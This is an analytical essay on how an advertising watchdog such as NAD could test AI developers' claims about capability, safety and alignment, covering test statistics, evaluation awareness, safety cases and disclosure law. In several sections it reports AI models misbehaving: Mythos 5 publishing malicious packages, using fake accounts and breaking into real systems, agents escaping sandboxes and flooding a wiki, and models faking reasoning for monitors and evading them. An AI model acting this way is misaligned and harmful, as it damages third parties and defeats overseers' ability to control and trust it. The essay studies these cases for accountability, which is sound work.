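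Advertisers can show NAD trade secrets in confidence, so access to the evidence need not be a serious obstacle. But seeing the evidence may not settle whether a claim is true. When METR assessed whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had access to this evidence, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

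Claims such as "best at coding", "expert-level" and "reliable" are harder for NAD to judge because there is no agreement on which tasks represent coding, which experts a model has to match or how often a reliable model can fail. NAD would have to invent a benchmark to decide each case. New test standards could settle these questions in advance, and could also specify how to set up rivals' models and how many times to run them. Until then, NAD could recommend a narrower claim, such as "the highest score of the five models we tested" on a named benchmark.

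Agreeing on the standards before a dispute begins would help. METR took about six months to run and report its second trial of programmers, and a standard NAD case can take 14 weeks. The developer may have replaced the model by the time either is finished. If a test were agreed in advance, the developer could run it before launch, when the law already requires it to have its evidence.

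## What evidence would support a claim that a model is safe or aligned

A developer can show that its model writes good code by publishing samples, but it has no equivalent way to show that the model is safe, because a safety claim is about what won't happen in uses that nobody has listed. Customers might ask the model to run a payroll, comfort a teenager or repair a server, often with tools that didn't exist when the developer tested it. Even thousands of successes may not be enough to support the claim, while a single failure may refute it.

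"Safe" also covers claims of very different strength. From the easiest to support to the hardest, they are:

1. The model passed a named test. OpenAI made a claim like this when it reported that GPT-6 Astra never overstepped its limits in one in-house test. It needs accurate records and a fair description of the test.

2. The model refuses a named kind of request at a stated rate. A developer that advertises a 99% refusal rate for questions about nerve agents needs to have tried the sort of questions people really send, including people who are trying to trick the model.

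3. The safeguards are adequate for a stated risk. Safeguards include the filters and monitors around a model as well as its training. The developer has to estimate how often they would fail and how much harm would follow, then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

4. The model is aligned. This is a claim about what the model would do in any situation, including one where it has real power and nobody is watching.

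### What 3,000 clean trials rule out

If a model never fails in 3,000 independent trials of a safety test, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. For other large numbers of trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

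That may sound reassuring, but if people use the model ten million times a day, a rate just below the limit would produce almost 10,000 failures daily:

| Trials with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day in ten million uses |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 |

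The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. How much this matters depends on how harmful each failure is, since ten thousand rude replies a day would be a nuisance but ten thousand deleted databases would be a catastrophe.

Larger tests only partly solve the problem. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a test of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at all would be a bit under 10%.

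The calculation also assumes that each trial uses a new situation, drawn at random from those the model will face. Developers often write a small number of scenarios and run each one repeatedly. Anthropic recently measured one kind of misbehavior with 12 scenarios, running each five times per model. If a developer's 3,000 trials are really 30 scenarios run 100 times each, and the scenario mostly determines whether the model fails, the evidence is closer to what 30 trials would provide. Even if the model passed every trial, it could still fail in almost 10% of scenarios. NAD should therefore ask how many different situations a developer tested, as well as how many trials it ran.

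### How well tests predict real use

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, had an unusual chance to compare safety tests with what happened after release. One of the tests was "challenging prompts", which OpenAI reports in its system cards. It uses real prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave, for example by producing banned sexual content.

The researchers examined 13 cases where the real rate of a type of banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The challenging prompts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 7 of them, about what chance would produce. The prompts are still useful for finding out how a model handles difficult requests. But if a developer's new model does better on them than its last one, that is only weak evidence for telling customers they will see less misbehavior.

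Williams and colleagues proposed a more realistic test. They took conversations that ChatGPT users had with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. The test correctly predicted whether the rate of misbehavior would rise or fall in 12 of the same 13 cases, and its estimates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

But one of those estimates was far too low. Some models had started using their web browser as a calculator while acting as if they had searched for something. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attributed most of the error to differences between their testing software and the software that runs ChatGPT. Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming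 that nothing had changed since the previous model.

They also found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehavior varied more while a single model was in use than it did from one model to the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this variation. A failure rate therefore needs a date, because a figure that was right in March could be wrong by May even if the developer hasn't released a new model.

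### Models that recognize tests

Another difficulty is that models can often tell when someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and real use, it labeled about 99% to 100% of standard test runs as tests, but only 5% of real conversations. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

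Models may distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones without their output showing it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could tell the two kinds of prompt apart better than chance from the internal activity of six models.

Developers now report evaluation awareness in their system cards, but the figures are hard to interpret. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts, the model's internal activity showed signs of test awareness that shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company did not say whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a judge who knows only that awareness affected 43% of transcripts can't tell whether the developer's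 results are too flattering.

The testing organization Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. The drop could mean that Sol recognized fewer tests, or only that it wrote about them less often.

Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, so the size of the effect could be quite different on other tasks.

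In contrast, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they studied behaved worse in safety tests than in similar real work for OpenAI's customers and users. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results a lot. Models did better when told the correct purpose and worse when told a wrong one. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model might also misbehave in a simulation because it has worked out that nobody will get hurt.

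So a judge can't lower every safety score by a standard amount, because the error could go in either direction and could differ between two models that a developer wants to compare. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test. NAD might sometimes have to decline to assess a claim for the same reason.

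### What real incidents revealed about Mythos 5

Anthropic described Mythos 5 in its system card as better aligned than other developers' models. Later, in September 2026, the company published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems.

All four incidents happened during cybersecurity exercises in which the model had to find a hidden piece of data. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but an outside testing company's exercises were connected to the internet by mistake. Mythos 5 went the furthest. It registered an account on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

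Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic largely accepted this as the explanation for its attacks. Its researchers then went back to points in the transcript, added clearer evidence that the internet was real, and let the model continue. The model usually kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. By September Anthropic therefore no longer accepted the simulation explanation, and concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it finish the task. Anthropic also acknowledged that its testing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

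The failures were rare enough that a normal test could easily have missed them. TechSpot reported that Anthropic's first review found three incidents, spanning six of 141,006 runs, or about one run in 23,500. If the failures had been spread evenly, a test with 3,000 runs would have had only a 12% chance of including at least one. But they were clustered. Four of the six runs were repeats of the same exercise, and the model attacked the same company in all four.

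Anthropic's tests had picked up a hint of the problem. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only one version's training included impossible tasks where the right response was to give up. The version trained without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version more useful, so the company released it. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the tasks was a mistake and probably made the model less aligned.

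A second set of incidents supports the view that something was wrong with Mythos 5 in particular. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave it a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorized actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

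The company has since built a simulated version of these exercises. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Neither Anthropic nor a rival should advertise these numbers without a lot of explanation, because the test software actively tries to provoke bad behavior and nobody knows how often such situations come up in real use. The newer models also did harm only when their output correctly described the environment as fake. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models do better because of improved training or because they recognize the test.

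None of this proves that Anthropic's original claim was false, because other developers' models have been involved in similar incidents. The claim could have had a reasonable basis when Anthropic made it, if the company had run fair comparisons. But Anthropic could not keep making the claim based on the old tests after learning what those tests had missed.

A claim about safeguards would have held up better than one about alignment. The models in these exercises ran without the filters that Anthropic puts on its public products. The company tested Claude Fable 5's filters on the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that they would have blocked all three. One of its internal monitors was much less effective. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's references to a simulation misled it. When researchers hid the model's reasoning from the monitor, it flagged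 about half.

Developers can use incidents to write better tests. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for very long tasks after it took unwanted actions, then wrote new tests based on the failures. It found that models that improved on those tests also behaved more safely in real use. A safety test needs this kind of evidence before anyone relies on it in advertising, though the evidence covers only failures that have already happened.

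### Safety scores that measure capability

An older worry was that safety tests weren't measuring safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores on safety benchmarks with general ability across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores rose with general ability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore make a model smarter and advertise the resulting rise in its safety scores as progress on safety.

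Such a claim can still be true. A model that knows more medicine will probably give less dangerous medical advice, and a customer may not care why. The claim would be misleading if the developer implied the model had become less likely to misuse its abilities, since a smarter model could be more dangerous in that respect. The obvious check is whether the safety score improved more than the model's general ability would predict.

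Many newer tests measure what a model tends to do, and their results don't simply follow ability. In one of Anthropic's new tests, a model could not complete the task without trying to break out of its closed environment. Mythos 5 tried in about 59% of runs, and Mythos 5.1, a more capable model, tried in none. The older and weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70%. But larger models also tend to be better at recognizing tests, so general ability may still affect the scores indirectly.

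### Safety cases

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases rather than relying on test scores alone. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Its writer starts with the main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Safety cases are probably the best available way to support the third kind of claim, that safeguards are adequate for a stated risk.

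One way to make a safety case is to argue that the model isn't capable of causing the harm. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* applies this to scheming, in which a model knowingly deceives its developer to pursue a different goal. The researchers tested whether Gemini models could work out facts about their own situation and get around oversight. A model that can't do these things very likely couldn't scheme successfully, whatever its goals.

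A developer can argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable of causing harm, which doesn't require knowing the model's goals. The argument stops working once models become capable enough, and OpenAI has already disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers asked it to. For a model that could cause harm, the developer has to argue that it wouldn't or that something would stop it.

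Anthropic has tried to make that broader argument. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models taking actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

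Experts disagree about how well the method suits AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that traditional safety cases depend on systems with clear boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, and that modern AI has none of these. An aircraft engineer can list most of the ways a wing might break, but nobody at Anthropic had listed the possibility of a cybersecurity exercise with no proper solution and an accidental internet connection. A traditional safety case is also supposed to be kept up to date until the system is retired, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), so a document written for launch would not be enough.

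Experts can also examine the same safety case and disagree about one step. METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's August report on AI speeding up AI research, with access to a private version of the report and a lot of other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

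Outside reviews vary in depth, too. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they worked only from the company's internal report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it didn't remove anything. A developer that advertised such a review as independent confirmation of its model's safety would overstate what the reviewers did.

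A safety case would make NAD's job easier, because it shows which evidence is supposed to support which claim. NAD could notice that a developer had no evidence for a step in the argument, or had tested a different version of the model. It would be much less able to decide how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable, and an advertising watchdog probably shouldn't decide that.

### Could anyone substantiate "aligned"?

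Probably no evidence available today would support an unqualified claim that a model is aligned. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the company's fixed tests, its monitoring and its attempts to provoke bad behavior, and explains where each falls short. Anthropic says that building tests that reliably find every alignment failure before release is "an unsolved problem". Either company would find it hard to tell NAD that the field has an accepted way to show that a model is aligned, so the claim would lack competent and reliable scientific evidence.

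A developer could object that this standard is too strict, since drug companies don't have to show that a medicine will never hurt anyone, and advertisers of other products can make comparisons without settling every scientific question. The objection has some merit. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, which suggests that researchers can agree on some large differences between models even though they don't agree on what alignment is. A developer might well be able to support a claim that one model attacks outside systems less often than another under stated conditions.

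But that claim is about attacking outside systems. Drug companies can say a medicine is safe because regulators and doctors have agreed on what to measure, in which patients and for how long. Until AI researchers agree on similar standards, calling a model "aligned" will lead customers to expect much more than the tests can show.

Narrower claims could meet the standard now. For example, a developer might write that in November 2026 it ran the release version 3,000 times across 30 scenarios, and that the model never exceeded its permissions. It could add that the model showed signs of recognizing the test in 40% of runs, and that the result doesn't establish how it will behave elsewhere. NAD could check every part of that statement without having a view on what alignment means.

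NAD would also need the full list of tests, as with benchmark scores, in case the developer had advertised only the ones its model passed. A more awkward objection is that someone deciding whether to give a model access to the company's bank account wants to know if it is safe, and they can't learn that from a sentence about 30 scenarios. The developer doesn't know whether the model is safe either.

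Developers could support stronger claims by making predictions. Williams and colleagues suggest publishing expected rates of misbehavior before a release and comparing them with what happens afterward. After several releases, anyone judging a developer's claims could see how often its forecasts had been right. A good record would be decent evidence for a claim about how the developer's next model will behave in ordinary use, but not for a claim about disasters too rare to have shown up yet.

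## Statements that understate what a model can do or what has gone wrong

A developer that forecasts how often its next model will misbehave gives outsiders something to check. One that would rather avoid the check can simply say less. This is underclaiming, and a developer can do it in at least four ways:

1. It leaves out a known risk or incident.
2. It reports that a model has little of some dangerous ability, after testing it weakly.
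3. It says nothing about a stronger model that its own staff are using.
4. It redefines a danger threshold so that a model falls below it.

When a company publishes a system card late or not at all, it can omit a lot of information at once. In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a model card, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. In both cases customers got the benchmark scores without the usual safety results, though this doesn't prove that either company had something to hide.

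Weak testing is harder to spot, because the developer does publish a number. That number depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to perform as well as it can. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of attempts. A developer that allows one try will report 5%. An attacker who can try 50 times, and can tell when a try has worked, will succeed about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) if the attempts are independent. Limiting the number of tries makes the model look harmless, the reverse of what happened on Chatbot Arena, where developers could make a model look better by publishing the best of many tries.

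Outside testers can get low scores for the same reason. They often share a single access point with usage limits, so they can't run large tests in the time before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). If a developer then announces that independent testers found nothing dangerous, that may be because they could do so little testing.

Safeguards can also hide an ability. A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent will look harmless if the developer publishes only the results of tests in which safeguards block the answer. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should report results both with and without safeguards, because people may get past the safeguards by writing a clever prompt, training the model further or stealing it.

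Developers can also use capability thresholds to understate what a model can do. *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025) reports that one of Anthropic's thresholds was whether a model could "significantly help" people with a basic science background to create and deploy weapons such as biological ones. If a developer replaced "significantly help" with "enable", the same model could fall below the threshold. Developers sometimes have good reasons to revise a threshold, so a judge would want to see the old wording, the new wording and the model's results against both. A company may not need to revise a vague threshold, because it can interpret the wording in its own favor.

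### When one sentence does both

Overclaiming and underclaiming sound like opposites, but a single sentence can do both, because being capable and being safe are different things:

| | Overstated | Understated |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | "The best at coding," based on a lead that could be luck | "It can't break into a network," based on one try per task |
| Danger | "Too dangerous to release," about a model much like its rivals | "It poses little risk," from a developer that has left out an incident |

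A developer that understates a model's danger by saying "it poses little risk" is overclaiming its safety. If the developer based that statement on weak hacking tests, it is also understating the model's capability. Because the developer needs evidence for its claim of low risk, a body like NAD can ask how hard the testers tried to get the model to hack.

Calling a model "too dangerous to release" overstates the danger if the evidence is weak, but it can also be a boast, because customers know that a model has to be good at something before it can be dangerous.

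### Danger as advertising

People have suspected AI developers of this kind of boasting for years. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it was worried about misuse, but gave a few news outlets access to a demonstration. Critics, including many academic researchers, thought the danger was overblown, and some wondered if the announcement was a publicity stunt, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI released the full model months later.

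The suspicion returned in 2026, when much more money was involved. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. They had to persuade investors that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were under control, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get Astra's strongest hacking abilities at first. This announcement could help OpenAI with both investors and governments. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what the companies had to gain from warning about their own products.

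A warning can be good marketing and still be true. Apart from any danger, Anthropic had a more mundane reason to hold back its first Mythos model, which was very expensive to run. But Mythos 5 later broke into real companies' systems, so Anthropic's warnings about that class of model clearly had some substance.

A judge could treat a claim of danger like any other claim about capability. If a developer tells customers that its model is too good at finding security flaws to release, it should be able to show the flaws, at least in confidence. The claim is more believable if the developer gives something up by withholding the model, and less believable if it sells access to selected customers at a high price.

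Exaggerated warnings arguably deserve more leniency than exaggerated reassurance, because a company that wrongly believes a model is dangerous will usually lose less than one that wrongly believes it is safe. But false alarms can lead people to ignore the next warning, or to support rules that mainly protect the company that raised the alarm.

### What the law says about silence

If a company makes no claim, there is usually nothing for it to substantiate. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) said that an omission is deceptive when, without the missing information, a claim or a reasonable belief about the product would mislead readers. It added that some omissions are not deceptive "even if providing the information would benefit consumers".

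The FTC (1984) worked out the details in a case about International Harvester's gasoline tractors. If a farmer loosened the fuel cap on a hot or running tractor, gasoline could spray out and catch fire. The company had made about 1.3 million of these tractors. In the 12 accidents known to have injured someone, one person died and eleven were burned. The company's manuals advised against removing the cap but did not make clear what could happen.

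The commissioners distinguished several kinds of silence. One is the half-truth, a claim that misleads because the seller has left out a qualification. One company advertised a diet product as containing "no dangerous drugs", although its active ingredients could harm people with diabetes or high blood pressure. A seller can also imply something false by saying nothing, when the circumstances give the silence a meaning. A shop that offers a used television tube for sale without comment implies that the tube is new, and anyone who sells a product implies that it is reasonably fit for use and free of gross safety hazards.

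A pure omission is different because the seller has not mentioned the subject and nothing gives the silence a particular meaning. The FTC does not treat pure omissions as deceptive. Customers can be mistaken about almost anything, so an advertisement that corrected every possible mistake would consist entirely of disclaimers. The commissioners' examples were the sodium in canned beans and the canner's policy on trade with Chile. Pure omissions also aren't generally deliberate.

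By this reasoning, International Harvester had not deceived anyone, because such a rare accident didn't make the tractors unfit for use. But the commissioners found its silence unfair, a separate violation with a harder test. The practice must cause substantial injury that outweighs any benefits and that customers could not reasonably avoid. Farmers couldn't reasonably protect themselves from a danger they had never heard of. The company's eventual warning campaign cost about $2.8 million, which the commissioners thought was small compared with the burns it could have prevented.

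A developer tells a half-truth, as POM Wonderful did about its heart studies, if it reports one test in which its model never overstepped its limits but leaves out another in which the model did. If the developer publishes only coding scores and a price, leaving out safety is probably a pure omission. A company could therefore get into more trouble for a partial safety section than for having none.

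A judge could still argue that selling an AI agent implies it has no gross safety hazards. It is unclear how rare a failure would have to be for the seller to avoid this argument, because the FTC counted accidents per tractor over more than 40 years. People may use a model millions of times a day, so one that fails once in a million uses could fail daily, even though it sounds safer than most tractors. The unfairness test might suit such cases better, but it is mainly useful to the FTC, because NAD's job is to review whether advertising is truthful.

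Investors face a similar gap. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored high-sulfur fuel oil, but its public offering documents didn't discuss a new international cap on sulfur in ship fuel. Macquarie's stock fell 41% when it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for that oil had declined. An investor sued under the main federal rule against securities fraud. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) that the rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions, even if another regulation required the company to disclose the missing fact.

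Securities law requires companies to disclose some facts, which advertising law mostly does not. Public companies have to report known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to affect their revenue, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can take action if they don't. Investors can also sue if the registration statement a company files to sell its shares omits required facts. This now matters for Anthropic, which has gone public. But these duties concern what could hurt the company's finances, so a company may not have to disclose that an agent escaped from a test if it did little damage.

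### The German wiki

OpenAI's handling of a 2026 incident shows how much a developer can leave unsaid without making a false claim. In May, AI agents working on ordinary web searches began posting on DSEWiki, a dormant German site for programmers. According to Willison's timeline, a volunteer started cleaning up on June 2. Two weeks later, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, and they responded to the deletion of pages in alphabetical order by making backup copies with names starting with ZZZ. The activity stopped on June 22, except for a final burst at the start of July.

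The public learned of the edits roughly ten weeks after June 22, and not from OpenAI. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*, Sydney Von Arx of the safety non-profit Nightingale and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found them in late August while looking for signs of unauthorized agent activity.

There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI knew much earlier. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that computers on OpenAI's network visited the wiki right before the activity stopped. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks. OpenAI said it had acted in good faith and disclosed relevant incidents, and denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

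A more serious incident came in between. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous attacker had got into its systems, and OpenAI said days later that its models were responsible. Two members of Congress then asked OpenAI if it knew of similar cases. According to Fortune (2026), one of them said OpenAI refused to answer.

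It's hard to find an advertising claim here for NAD to review. OpenAI's description of Astra as its best-aligned model yet compares Astra with older models, so an older model's misbehavior doesn't contradict it. If OpenAI had told customers that the Hugging Face attack was the only time its agents had escaped its control, that would have been false or at best a half-truth, but refusing to answer a question is neither.

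Other rules didn't fill the gap very well. No federal law required OpenAI to disclose the incident, and California's frontier AI law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, according to KQED. The EU requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or two days for the worst. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki but wouldn't say when. The Next Web notes that the EU code OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit neatly into either category. OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for reporting such behavior.

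Many more incidents may be undisclosed. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic model behavior. That figure includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehavior, and most of the incidents are not known to have done any harm.

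Developers also run hundreds of thousands of tests, so even a low failure rate produces a large count. Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model tried to escape a closed test environment in 1.5% of runs of a task it couldn't otherwise solve. A rate reported with its test conditions is more useful than a raw total, but it can't replace a list of incidents outside the tests, where nobody chose the conditions.

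### Stronger models in the lab

Mills' *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that both companies have internal models far more powerful than anything they sell. The sources said these models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models internal or stop training new ones.

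The sources were anonymous and the article gives no test results, so outsiders can't tell how large the gap is. Anthropic had given some figures for an earlier case, "Model 2", in its August risk report. Staff used the model heavily, and the company had no plans to release it. It scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, though the report covered events only up to mid-July.

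Anthropic also admitted that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). If an older model already gets nearly every question right, a much better one will score about the same. A developer can therefore unintentionally understate what its model can do by continuing to report a test that has become too easy.

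Advertising law has little bearing on a model that nobody can buy. Anthropic's page for Claude Fable 5.2 calls it "Our most capable model for technical work". Most customers would take this to mean the most capable model on offer, though it could be literally false if the company is running a stronger one internally. Knowing about the stronger model probably wouldn't change what customers buy.

The people with the most reason to care about an unreleased model may not be customers. Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." That is a good argument for telling the public about internal models, but the law on deceptive advertising covers only what would mislead a buyer.

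### The missing complainant

Competitors bring most of NAD's cases. They have no reason to pay a filing fee to prove that a rival's model is better than advertised, because doing so would promote the rival's product.

A competitor may gain from showing that a rival's model is more dangerous than advertised. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies that keep their models on their own servers stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that open-weight models are harder to keep safe because the developer can't withdraw them or update their safeguards after release. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say that such scrutiny could entrench the largest companies. Both points could be right. A self-interested complaint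 can still be accurate, and NAD regularly handles complaints of this kind.

But a rival can test only the models it can access. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and see what it will do, but outsiders can't do that with a model OpenAI hasn't released, and they can't read OpenAI's internal incident log. A hacked company, two researchers searching the web and employees talking to journalists revealed the 2026 incidents. The researchers' non-profit could file a complaint with NAD, but only about an advertisement.

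### Reasons for keeping quiet

Developers do have legitimate reasons for silence, and security is probably the best. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could help someone repeat the escape before anyone fixes the weakness. Software companies commonly fix the flaw first and publish the details later. Security concerns justify a delay and some missing detail, but they are a poor excuse in the wiki case, because the agents' messages were on a public website the whole time.

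Preventing misuse is a good reason to withhold the prompts that get a model to explain how to make a weapon, but a much weaker reason to withhold the score, the number of attempts or the fact that the model did better with its safeguards off. A reader can learn from this information that a danger exists without learning how to exploit it.

Competition is a more doubtful reason. News of a stronger model may push rivals to move faster, and Mowshowitz suggests this worry as a possible reason for not releasing Model 2. But developers are not very consistent about it. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI has published solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems that an unreleased model helped to find. Rivals could learn a lot about the two companies' lead from those announcements. A company that willingly reveals an internal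 model's successes can't easily argue that competition prevents it from revealing the same model's failures.

The last reason comes from advertising law. According to ZURB, a lawyer told TechCrunch that a very specific safety promise can become a deceptive marketing claim if the company fails to keep it. This may partly explain why developers have published so little about what they would do if a model escaped. When Guidelight AI Standards graded five developers on their published containment plans, the best score was three out of five.

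A watchdog that punished specific statements and ignored silence would make this worse. The FTC's commissioners noted a similar problem in the tractor case, that a seller forced to disclose one fact may volunteer fewer others. The public could lose most of what it now knows about how AI models fail, because developers publish much of it by choice.

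## Who complains, who judges and who obeys

NAD can act on a misleading statement only if somebody, including its own staff, opens a case about it. Competitors brought about three-quarters of the cases it closed in 2025, and NAD's staff opened nearly all the rest. The split was similar in 2024, when BBB National Programs counted 101 cases from competitors, 24 from NAD and three from public-interest groups.

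These figures may overstate the already small part that outsiders play. Animal Partisan, an animal welfare group, brought one of the three public-interest cases in 2025. It challenged Certified Angus Beef's advertising, which NAD found was supported. Judging by the list of decisions, the other two cases came from industry groups for bottled water and cookware. No consumer brought a case in either year, although anyone may file one.

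An AI safety non-profit could still complain, and it might not have to pay, because BBB National Programs' rules set filing fees only for "competitive challenges". But under the same rules, NAD tells the advertiser who complained, and a law firm may not file for a client it won't name. So an employee who knew that a developer's safety claim was wrong couldn't challenge it anonymously.

### Fees and evidence

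A company pays between $8,400 and $50,400 to bring a standard case and between $25,200 and $82,950 to bring a complex one, according to the fees BBB National Programs listed in January 2026. The fee depends on the company's revenue, and the organization's "National Partners" get a 20% discount. Lawyers and testing probably cost more than the fee, but OpenAI or Google could easily afford all of it.

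The evidence rules might put them off more. NAD won't consider any data that a challenger keeps from the advertiser. If Anthropic used a private set of test questions to challenge one of OpenAI's claims, it would have to give OpenAI enough of the test for an expert to evaluate it. A private test is much less useful once a rival has seen it. The rules restrict such material to people working on the case, but Anthropic would have to trust OpenAI to follow them.

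Daniel Kaufman, a lawyer, said on BakerHostetler's podcast that NAD now tends to accept advertisers' requests to keep trade secrets from challengers, which frustrates challengers because they can't respond to evidence they haven't seen. However, NAD may give that evidence less weight if the challenger can explain what information it lacks and why that matters. This problem would come up regularly in AI, where a rival's researchers are often best able to find the flaw in a test.

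The BakerHostetler lawyers also said that NAD had recently ruled against several advertisers because it couldn't properly assess their testing, and that sending only a summary had become risky. A developer that answered a challenge with a two-page summary of its alignment tests could lose even if no one showed that its model was misaligned.

### Why phone companies complain and AI developers don't

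Telecommunications accounted for 17 of NAD's challenges in 2025, and AT&T brought seven of the cases that closed that year. Frontier AI developers brought none against each other.

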